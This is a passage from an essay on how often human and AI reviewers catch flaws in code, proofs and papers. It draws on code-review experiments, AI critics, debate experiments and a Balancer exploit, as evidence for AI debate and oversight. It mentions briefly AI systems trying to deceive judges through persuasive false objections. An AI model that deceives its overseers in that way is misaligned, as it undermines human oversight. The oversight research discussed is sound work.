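Hiring several reviewers would help, but finding every vulnerability would take many of them. If each reviewer has a one in three chance of finding each vulnerability, and their misses are independent, six reviewers have a 91% chance of finding any given vulnerability. The client would need eleven reviewers for a 90% chance of finding all seven. Both estimates are optimistic because reviewers tend to miss the same things. Somebody would also have to sort through eleven sets of false reports.

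### Where the error is in the code

A reviewer's chance of finding a bug can also depend on where it comes in the reading order. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 participants to review a change to five files without telling them that two of the files contained unrelated bugs. Some participants saw one buggy file first and the other last, and the rest saw those two files in swapped positions.

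The file's position made no difference to whether participants found one of the bugs. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. Odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so the share of reviewers who find it falls by less than 64%. If 60% found the bug when its file came first, for example, the odds would be 1.5 to 1. Cutting them by 64% gives 0.54 to 1, so about 35% would find it when the file came last.

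Fregnan and colleagues also analysed 219,476 proposed changes from 138 Java projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a blog post that reanalysed their data, found that the number of comments falls by about 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many comments as the first, and the tenth about a fifth as many.

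If the pattern continued, a change with 20 files would receive only about 17% more comments than one with 10. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because the later files in real projects may need less discussion. The experiment avoids this problem because it put the same bug in both positions, but it tested only two bugs.

According to *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023), most popular review tools list files alphabetically. A bug may therefore be harder to find if its file's name comes late in the alphabet. In a debate, the judge goes straight to the disputed line, so its position in the original shouldn't matter.

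### Judging one sentence at a time

The reviewers in these experiments had to search for an error as well as recognise it. Recchia and colleagues provide figures for recognition in FindTheFlaws, a group of datasets for testing oversight methods. One dataset contains 452 short arguments that early 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Half of the arguments defend the wrong answer to a question. The errors are the models' own rather than planted, but experts checked every sentence and marked any that were illogical, untrue or misleading, so the researchers could still count misses.

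To measure human performance, the researchers had experts judge every sentence in 20 arguments from each field. They flagged 82% of the flawed sentences in law, 87% in Lojban and 90% in surgery, and wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of the sound ones. The judge in the earlier calculations, who recognises 80% of flaws and rejects 5% of sound steps, would be about as good.

Experts who flagged the right sentence did not always see what was wrong with it. In Lojban and surgery, they gave the same reason as the original reviewers for about 85% of the flawed sentences, but in law for only 59%. An AI model decided whether two explanations matched, so some mismatches may be differences in wording.

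The figures are probably higher than a judge would achieve on difficult research. Recchia and colleagues left out almost a fifth of the sentences because only one of the original reviewers had objected to them, and these are likely to include the hardest cases. Flawed sentences were also common (more than half of those in Lojban), so the experts had reason to be suspicious throughout. Someone checking a 1,000-step proof with one flaw would read hundreds of sound steps in a row.

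#### When the reviewer doesn't know the answer

Clinicians did much worse with another FindTheFlaws dataset, which contains GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice medical exam questions. The researchers mostly chose questions the model had got wrong. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. The clinician whose results serve as the human baseline recognised only 44% of the wrong answers as wrong, and identified the error in 34%. The same clinician accepted 92% of the right answers.

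These answers were short, so the clinicians had little to search through. They probably struggled because they didn't know the correct answers themselves. Each clinician's own choices matched the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. As with the four mathematicians who got stuck on the proof about perfect numbers, showing them where to look would not have been enough.

#### When the reviewer can run a test

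Programmers did best. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert a subtle bug into short solutions to programming-contest problems, then kept only bugs that made a program fail its tests and that GPT-4 didn't detect. The human reviewers recognised 98% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected 1% of the sound ones. Anyone who called a program wrong had to supply an input on which it failed, which made mistaken objections easy to catch. But such an input shows that a program is faulty without locating the bug, so the 98% measures only detection.

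The same reviewers had more trouble with written arguments about the programs. They identified the flaw 60% of the time when an argument reached the wrong conclusion about whether a program worked, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues caution that skilled programmers often disagreed about what was wrong with the second kind of argument. Still, the result fits the history of mathematics, where wrong proofs of true theorems are especially hard to notice.

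### The detection rates side by side

The table puts the shortest material first.

| Material and time | Reviewers | Flaws they found | Sound work they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence of a short argument about law | One lawyer | 82% | 4% |
| One sentence of a short argument about Lojban | One expert | 87% | 1% |
| One sentence of a short argument about surgery | Three clinicians, by majority vote | 90% | 9% |
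| Short proof with one false step, read in one sitting | 20 research mathematicians | All 20 rejected the proof | 6 of 20 rejected a sound proof |
| Short program with a planted bug | Programmers | 98% | 1% |
| AI answer to a medical question, median 29 minutes | One clinician | 44% | 8% |
| Medical paper with nine major errors, due in three weeks | 418 to 522 *BMJ* reviewers per paper | 29% to 33% | No sound papers included |
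| Medical paper with eight errors | 221 *BMJ* reviewers | About 25% | No sound papers included |
| Small web application with seven vulnerabilities | 30 hired developers | Nobody found all seven | More false reports from those who found more |

Detection was above 80% for single sentences, short proofs and short programs, and a third or less for whole papers. We would expect this if searching is harder than recognising. But the experiments also differ in subject, type of error and expertise, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from length. The medical answers show that length isn't the only cause. A better test would give the same experts the same flaw, once inside a long document and once on its own.

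The entries also measure slightly different things. Reviewers of the proofs, programs and medical answers got credit for the right verdict even if they didn't find the flaw. Reviewers of the medical papers got credit only for errors they described in their reports, so an error that a reviewer noticed but didn't mention would count as missed.

### Are planted errors easier to find than natural ones?

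Experimenters can plant only errors they are sure are errors. This rules out many of the disputed gaps and unstated assumptions that take up a referee's time, which probably makes planted errors easier to judge. A sentence changed in a finished paper can also be inconsistent with the rest, and an alert reader may notice the mismatch without understanding the method. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that *BMJ* reviewers wouldn't normally see papers as poor as the test papers.

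In other ways, planted errors may be harder to find. The rest of the paper has usually passed review already, so it contains fewer signs, such as careless writing, of where a referee should slow down. Some reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' trial discovered that their paper came from a published article. Some of them assumed it must be good, while others realised somebody had tampered with it and looked harder.

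There is a little evidence about natural errors in similar papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomised trials, slightly below the quarter to a third of errors that reviewers found in the planted-error experiments. The comparison is rough, because reporting deficiencies are often omissions, which are easy to overlook. But it gives no reason to think that reviewers do much better on ordinary papers than on papers with planted errors.

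For code, the choice of errors may matter more. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, point out that studies of code review often focus on known vulnerabilities and neglect coding weaknesses, the poor practices that can lead to security problems. Reviewers can learn to recognise well-known types of vulnerability such as SQL injection, so the experiment with 30 developers is weaker evidence of how well they find flaws peculiar to one program, where they first have to work out what the code should do.

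It can be unclear where a planted error starts. FindTheFlaws includes 191 wrong solutions to graduate-level science questions, which experts had edited to make the errors subtle. A language model given both the correct solution and the wrong one agreed with the authors about the first error only 74% of the time. If human reviewers disagreed as often about where an error starts, some of their apparent misses would be differences of opinion.

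Recchia and colleagues also warn that the planted errors in their study may not resemble those of an AI system that is trying to deceive or has been trained in debate. The average detection rate for planted errors could greatly overstate how often reviewers would catch such a system's errors, even if it were accurate for honest mistakes.

### Motivation in experiments and in real reviews

A reviewer in an experiment loses nothing by missing an error. Schroter and colleagues didn't pay their reviewers and told them that the papers were part of a study. The researchers suggest that this could have made reviewers less careful, or more careful because somebody was checking their work.

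The evidence suggests that knowing about the study made little difference. Godlee and colleagues sent their paper to one group of reviewers in the journal's usual way, without saying it was a test, and found no significant differences between any of the groups. In another trial of peer review, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans (1998) also found no apparent Hawthorne effect, a change in people's behaviour when they know researchers are watching.

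Attempts to make reviewing more enjoyable may not help much either. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises an experiment in which 183 students did five code reviews each, some with a tool that turned reviewing into a game. The game had no effect on the quality of the reviews. The students were doing exercises and, unlike engineers, would not have to maintain the code, so this is weak evidence about the effect of having something at stake.

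A larger bias may come from who takes part. Only 48% of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues considered joined their trial. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. If people who refuse to take part resemble those who drop out, the published averages overstate how many errors reviewers find. But the trial could also understate what reviewers find in practice, because it sent everyone the same three papers, while an editor can choose a specialist for each one.

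Reviewers' expectations may also affect what they find. During the medical exam study, the researchers began telling clinicians that the AI system got only 20% of the questions right. After this warning, one clinician's agreement with the AI fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, who each answered a share of the same questions, agreed with the AI 54% of the time both before and after the warning.

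## Experiments with guidance: reviewers told what or where to check

In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested how much it helps to tell reviewers only that something is wrong. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years' experience as professional programmers, to review about 140 lines of code from a program that manages employees' vacations. Each participant got a version with one of two flaws, chosen at random.

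Both flaws come from trusting user input. One version allowed SQL injection through the employee ID. The other let employees buy a negative number of vacation days, so if a day costs €100, an employee who orders −5 days receives €500.

The participants didn't know at first that the study was about security. After the participants had handed in their reviews, Braz and colleagues told them the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

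| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 of the other 28 (46%) | 7 of the other 52 (13%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped, but two thirds of the reviewers still missed the negative-number flaw in code they could read in under an hour. Anyone can understand that flaw from a one-sentence explanation, so most of the difficulty was probably in finding it. Many of those who found the SQL injection, a textbook attack, said they had recognised it from training or experience, but a missing check on a number has no such familiar sign.

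The warning also misled some reviewers, because a true but vague warning can strengthen a wrong suspicion. Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary bug in the code, and eight reviewers who missed the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken that bug for the vulnerability.

No group reread the code without a warning, so some of the gain may have come from the second reading. But none of the 70 participants who missed the ordinary bug the first time reported it the second time, so the change of focus probably mattered more than the extra reading.

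### Naming the kind of flaw

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) compared four groups of reviewers, 150 people in total, who received their instructions at the start. They reviewed 160 lines of code that registers website users. If registration failed, the code copied users' private details into a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

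One group received no instructions about security, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Two of those three also had a checklist, one group with 22 questions and the other with only the seven relevant to this code. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
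| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A simple instruction made a large difference, and the checklists added little or nothing. With the short checklist, three more people found the MD5 flaw than with the instruction alone, which could easily be chance. Reviewers who missed that flaw despite the instruction mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience, and a checklist question about weak encryption can't help someone who doesn't know that MD5 is weak.

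A reviewer who is correctly told what kind of flaw to look for may still have a substantial chance of missing it in 160 lines of code. Neither experiment shows what happens when the guidance is wrong, because every version of the code was flawed and every warning was true.

### Critiques written by AI

A written critique describes a particular problem, so the reviewer has much less to search for. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this with summaries of passages that were very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Reviewers who saw eight critiques from an OpenAI model, which they could use, edit or ignore, listed about 50% more problems than reviewers who worked alone.

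A longer list isn't necessarily a better one, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries that each contained a deliberate flaw. Reviewers named the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when given eight critiques. Giving the summary a low mark didn't count as naming the flaw. When assisted reviewers missed it, either none of the critiques mentioned the flaw or the reviewer passed over one that did, and the 45% figure doesn't separate these causes.

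The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 73% of the objections from reviewers working alone and 71% of those from reviewers with help. But reviewers with help made more objections, so they also made more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with about 0.23 for reviewers working alone.

According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, so the task wasn't especially hard. The models were better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at writing a critique that explained the flaw, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models.

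#### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on short pieces of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs, aiming for ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, mainly because people working alone wrote fewer comments.

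McAleese and colleagues also had contractors start from CriticGPT's comments and delete, edit or add to them. On code with naturally occurring bugs, these teams wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The people therefore filtered the critic's comments, much as a debate judge should, but the teams still reported more of these false or trivial problems than people working alone.

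Another test used answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Second reviewers who saw an objection from CriticGPT marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw no critique. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. Some reviewers may also have lowered their marks because a mistaken objection persuaded them.

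All the code in these tests was short. McAleese and colleagues didn't study programs with several files, or bugs spread over many lines, which they expected to be harder to locate and explain.

#### Studies from 2026

More recent experiments with people have covered other kinds of work, and their results vary.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to telling reviewers where to look. Reviewers checked whether filings met each legal requirement for a default judgment, which is a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. An AI system that supplied citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, cut their time by more than 25%, and reduced errors about the debtor's address by 48%. Reviewers with citations didn't appear to miss more problems than those without. These results are encouraging, but finding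 an address in a court filing is much easier than judging a step in a proof.

Experts did worse when they had to judge an AI system's opinion. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They also revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) as after a right one (17%). The experts in *FindTheFlaws* did far better on single sentences, but the quality of teaching is much less clear-cut than whether a sentence is true.

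*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI reviewers' criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists found some of the criticisms convincing, and one said an AI reviewer had raised a major issue that none of the human reviewers had raised. Without a known right answer, however, these judgments can't show how often the scientists were correct.

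### Debates with human judges

Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story of around 5,000 words argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who hadn't read it. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer.

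*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used similar stories with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates without the hidden story. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

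| Study | Material behind the debate | What the judge read | Right without a debate | Right after one adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story of around 5,000 words | About 1,000 words | About 50%, by guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | A story of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words | Up to 900 words | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | No set text | Up to 600 words | 41% | 49% | 58% |

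In all three studies, judges only had to pick one of two answers, so they could be scored as correct without identifying a flaw in the losing side's argument. The debaters also argued freely for a few rounds instead of repeatedly halving the disputed material until one step remained, so the experiments don't test the procedure that makes debate attractive for very long arguments.

The judges in Carro and colleagues' study improved, but their final accuracy was only 57.6% (53 of 92 judges were correct). With so few judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. In the debates about stories, both sides had to quote the text accurately, but these debates had no such text. Khan and colleagues had also trained 30 judges and kept the best 21, whereas Carro and colleagues recruited people online for a single debate each.

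Combining several judges helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted judges' votes by their confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Across two of the human conditions, 75% of judges who were at least 85% confident were right, compared with 61% of all judges, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

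When weaker AI judges replaced people, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

#### Why judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues examined the debates that the judge got wrong. In 46%, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after one round or just after switching sides, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. Many of the errors therefore came from the honest debater, who serves as the judge's guide. This fits the earlier calculation, in which improving the guide helped more than improving the judge.

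With a single adviser, the most common cause was instead that the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to grow as advisers become more skilled, but they expect more skilled honest debaters to miss fewer arguments. Khan and colleagues found this pattern when they made AI systems more persuasive, as the accuracy of AI judges rose in debates and fell in consultancies.

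### How often AI finds the wrong step

A critic can detect that a proof is wrong but point the judge to a sound step, so *FaithSieve* (2026) scores detecting and locating errors separately. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that a checker correctly calls right or wrong. Exact accuracy also requires the checker to name the first erroneous step in each wrong proof.

The first error may also be harmless, so a debate judge needs a pointer to the first fatal one. For the same reason, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has human annotators mark the first fatal error and list any recoverable errors before it, such as a slip in notation or a small missing justification.

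In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues compared two of the strongest models of the time with four smaller ones that anyone could download. The models judged AI-written proofs of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong proofs a model rejects and the share of sound proofs it accepts, ranged from 76.6% for the small model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's best checkers probably do better on such problems.

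Smaller models mostly failed by accepting wrong proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing justification without mentioning that the proof lacked one. One of the researchers' remedies uses this tendency to fill gaps by asking the model to repair the proof, then to reject the original proof if the repair was substantial.

#### Did the models find the real error?

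Balanced accuracy measures only detection, so Naik and colleagues also tested whether models could locate the error. They took 140 wrong proofs and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using a correct proof and the marking scheme. They then searched for sets of instructions that would lead a small model, GPT-OSS-120B, to the same errors. With the strictest single set, the model found the error in 108 of the 140 proofs (77%). With twelve sets, at least one led it to the right error in nearly every proof.

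The search used the same 140 proofs, so the result is optimistic for new ones. The instructions worked better with some other models than with others. GPT-OSS-20B flagged 137 of the wrong proofs and identified the known error in about 85% of those. Qwen3.5-35B was about as accurate on the proofs it flagged, but it flagged only 90, so it found the known error in about 54% of the 140. GPT-5 Mini described the reference errors, and people inspected only 15 of its descriptions, so they are less certain than an expert's would be.

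Strict instructions also caused false alarms, with some of the twelve sets leading the model to reject up to 37% of sound proofs. In a separate comparison, even the strongest models rejected many sound proofs when told to check strictly step by step. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem. A human who sees only one step could make the same mistake.

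They reduced false alarms by combining twelve verdicts and accepting a proof if at least eight were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of problems. Sun uses a second check instead. After a model flags a step, another instruction tells it to look up the relevant definitions and assumptions and decide whether the objection shows that the step is invalid. If it doesn't, the step is treated as unresolved again.

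#### From short proofs to long ones

Olympiad proofs are short, and false alarms accumulate as proofs get longer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 200 competition-level proofs in which every step is labeled, and it rejects a whole proof if any step is rejected. Under that rule, a checker that wrongly rejected 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, would reject 18% of sound 20-step proofs and almost every sound 1,000-step proof.

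Flagging suspected flaws in a long argument therefore requires much higher accuracy on each step than flagging them in a short one, unless a second check removes most of the false objections. In a debate, the opponent and the judge share that second check.

### When the pointer is wrong

How well a judge can remove false objections depends on how persuasive they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured how people respond to an AI adviser that is usually right. Its 192 participants each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, each with two possible answers. They first answered alone, then discussed the question with an OpenAI model and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model's initial answer was wrong on one of each participant's four questions.

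The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. When the model's initial answer was right, participants answered correctly about 82% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so in only 72 of 192 conversations (38%). That figure overstates their ability to catch mistakes, because in 20 of those 72 conversations the model changed to the right answer itself.

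Participants moved towards the model's advice even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Someone who began at 50% confidence in the model's answer and shifted by the average amount would end up at 82% when the answer was right and 69% when it was wrong.

Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the discussion. They shifted less towards the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both sides seems to protect people from bad advice, which gives some support to using debate rather than a single critic, but it may also make them trust good advice less.

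A single adviser can also talk people out of true beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people's judgements of COVID-19 claims. Among those whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% after an AI adviser argued against their initial belief.

Giving reviewers the same guidance may also make their judgments less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a machine-learning paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but if a shared critique makes reviewers' verdicts more alike, a mistaken critique will mislead several of them at once.

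#### What persuasive false objections would cost

An invented example shows how much depends on the judge. Of 1,000 proofs, 60 are wrong, which is close to the rate of serious errors in the MathArena search. An AI critic points to the real flaw in 77% of the wrong proofs and, like a very strict checker, objects to 37% of the sound ones. The judge sees 46 correct objections and 348 false ones, and recognises 80% of the real flaws.

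| Share of false objections the judge believes | Wrong proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 17 | 69% |
| 30% | 37 | 104 | 26% |

A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate makes a poor critic fairly useful. If the critic's false objections persuade him 30% of the time, most of his rejections are mistakes, even though he recognises real flaws just as well. We can't tell from the low false-alarm rates in FindTheFlaws which row is more realistic, because nobody there was trying to persuade the experts that a sound sentence was flawed.

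### An expert and one step of a long argument

None of the experiments above gave an expert one disputed step to check from an argument too long to read in full. Braz and colleagues' reviewers still had to search the code. Reviewers of the summaries and of the code in the CriticGPT study could read everything in an hour. The judges who relied on extracts from a longer text weren't experts, and they chose between two answers to a question about a story.

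The expert would have to trust a debater to supply the earlier definitions the step relies on, or look for them. Judges of the story debates did well with quotations the debaters had chosen, but a line of dialogue needs far less explanation than a definition in research mathematics. In the dispute over the abc conjecture, specialists who know exactly which equation is in question still can't settle it.

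The expert also has to decide whether the flaw matters. AdvancedMathBench's annotators assess the whole proof, and an error counts as recoverable only if correcting it leaves the main strategy intact. Someone who sees only one step can't judge this without knowing how the rest of the proof uses it.

Researchers could run a direct test using long proofs that a proof assistant has already checked, so they know the original steps are sound. They would plant a flaw in some copies. One group of experts would search the whole proof. A second would see the flawed step with a correct objection, and a third would see a sound step with a false but plausible objection. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 60% one would take about 80 verdicts in each group. An AI system trained to win debates should write the false objections, since an honest critic's mistakes may be much easier to dismiss.

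## Field evidence: reviewed and audited software that failed

Many open-source projects review every change before accepting it. They publish the reviews, so researchers can study how reviewers handle real flaws in their ordinary work.

Bosu, Carver and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, searched 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects for comments that raised a security problem. They confirmed 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650 requests. With flaws this rare, reviewers who wrongly flagged even 1% of safe changes would have raised far more mistaken objections than correct ones.

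Changes by less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable, and larger changes were also at higher risk. But experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes, presumably because they wrote most of the code. A reviewer who looked closely only at changes by less experienced contributors would have skimmed most of the vulnerable ones.

*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a study by Alfadel and colleagues of ten popular JavaScript projects. They found that reviewers seldom raised security problems, but that developers resolved most of the problems reviewers did raise.

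### What reviewers missed in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares 516 code reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that approved a change containing a flaw somebody found later. The reviews come from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught in this sample |
|---|---|---|---|
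| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Poor access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 | 5% |
| Failing to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 0% |

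Paul and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a reviewer has to know. Reviewers could recognise most of the flaws they caught from a few lines of code. The C function "strcpy", for example, copies text without checking that it fits, so a call to it is suspicious wherever it appears. But to see that a program uses memory after releasing it, a reviewer has to connect two places in the code that may be far apart.

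Pointing to one line would therefore help less with the second kind of flaw, because the judge would need to see both the line that releases the memory and the line that uses it, and confirm that the program can run them in that order.

#### The conditions of the review

Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when a change touched many directories or when the file had already been changed many times. They were more likely to catch one if they had done a large share of the file's earlier reviews, or if they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. The odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times as high in bug fixes as in other changes.

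The number of reviewers made no significant difference, and people who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or spend less time on each change.

Reviewers caught more flaws in longer reviews, but finding flaws may have made the reviews longer. Paul and colleagues measured a review's length as the time until the project accepted or abandoned the change, which includes any time the author spent fixing flaws the reviewer found.

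In a study of the Chromium project by Munaiah and colleagues, code reviews that missed a vulnerability had less inquisitive discussions. This fits how Nick Katz exposed the gap in Wiles's proof, by asking about every step he couldn't follow.

### Why review records don't give a detection rate

Reviewers caught the flaw in 516 of these 890 reviews, or 58%, but that isn't their detection rate, because Paul and colleagues collected the caught and missed flaws in different ways. To find caught flaws, they searched reviewers' comments for 105 words such as "overflow" and "race", then read the results. To find missed flaws, they traced 239 security bugs that developers had later fixed back to the changes that introduced them.

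Suppose a project has had 2,000 flaws and reviewers caught half. A keyword search finds 500 of the 1,000 caught flaws, and people have so far discovered 400 of the 1,000 missed ones. The apparent detection rate is 500 out of 900, or 56%. If people had discovered only 100 of the missed flaws, the apparent rate would be 83%, even though reviewers had still caught half of all the flaws.

Odds ratios are more reliable here. The comparison between bug fixes and other changes is still correct if the search finds the same share of caught flaws in both and people discover the same share of missed flaws in both. The comparison between types of flaw is less reliable because, for example, automated tests are good at finding uses of released memory, which adds more of those flaws to the missed group.

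The records don't give a false-alarm rate either. Paul and colleagues read 1,337 comments closely to find their 516 successful reviews, but some of the remaining comments weren't about security, so they can't all be counted as false alarms.

### The rounding error in Balancer

Audits leave more detailed records of individual flaws. An audit is a paid, time-limited review of code by outside specialists, with a stated scope. Cryptocurrency companies often publish their audits, and anyone can inspect a theft on a public blockchain.

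On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move money). Customers trade with pools of tokens that other users deposited. Depositors receive shares in the pool, and the share price depends on the pool's total value divided by the number of shares.

Balancer's software counts in whole units, and a typical token consists of $10^{18}$ of them. Some of its pools held tokens with slightly different values, so the software multiplied amounts by an exchange rate before calculating a price, then dropped any fraction. If a customer takes $a$ units at rate $r$, the software should charge for $ar$ units but charges for the whole number below it, written $\lfloor ar\rfloor$. The share of the value that it overlooks is

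$$1-\frac{\lfloor ar\rfloor}{ar}<\frac{1}{ar}$$

This is tiny for ordinary trades but large for very small ones. The examples below use figures from CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*, BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026), and Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues at the audit firm OpenZeppelin (2025).

| Units taken | Exchange rate | Exact value | Value after rounding | Share overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
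| 4 | 1.218 | 4.87 | 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.115 | 8.92 | 8 | 10% |
| 17 | 1.058 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 17,000,000 | 1.058 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

#### How a lost fraction became profitable

The software never overlooks as much as one unit per trade, which is worth far less than a cent. The attackers made it matter in four steps:

1. They borrowed shares in the pool. Balancer let users make a batch of trades and settle only at the end, so they didn't need to own any shares first.
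2. They exchanged the shares for nearly all the pool's tokens, leaving so few units that rounding mattered.
3. They traded tiny amounts back and forth. Each round reduced the value of what was left, while the number of remaining shares stayed the same.
4. They bought shares back at the new, much lower price, repaid their debt and kept the rest of the tokens.

Suppose a pool holds a million coins and has issued a million shares, each worth one coin. An attacker borrows 999,900 shares and exchanges them for 999,900 coins, which leaves 100 coins and 100 shares. Rounding errors then remove 90 of the remaining coins, which cuts the price of every share to a tenth of a coin. The attacker buys back 999,900 shares for 99,990 coins and keeps about 900,000 coins.

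In one pool that CertiK examined, the attacker exchanged about 6,826 shares for 4,271 tokens of one kind and 1,977 of another. After 25 rounds of small trades, a slightly larger number of shares cost only 11 tokens of the first kind and 13 of the second.

Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, counted at least 65 small trades in a single transaction. If each trade took 10% of the remaining value, about a thousandth of the original value would be left after 65 trades. Barda and colleagues explain that the rounding flaw survived extensive audits because traditional testing checks whether each operation is correct, not what an attacker can do by combining many operations.

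### Eleven audits, three of the pools that failed

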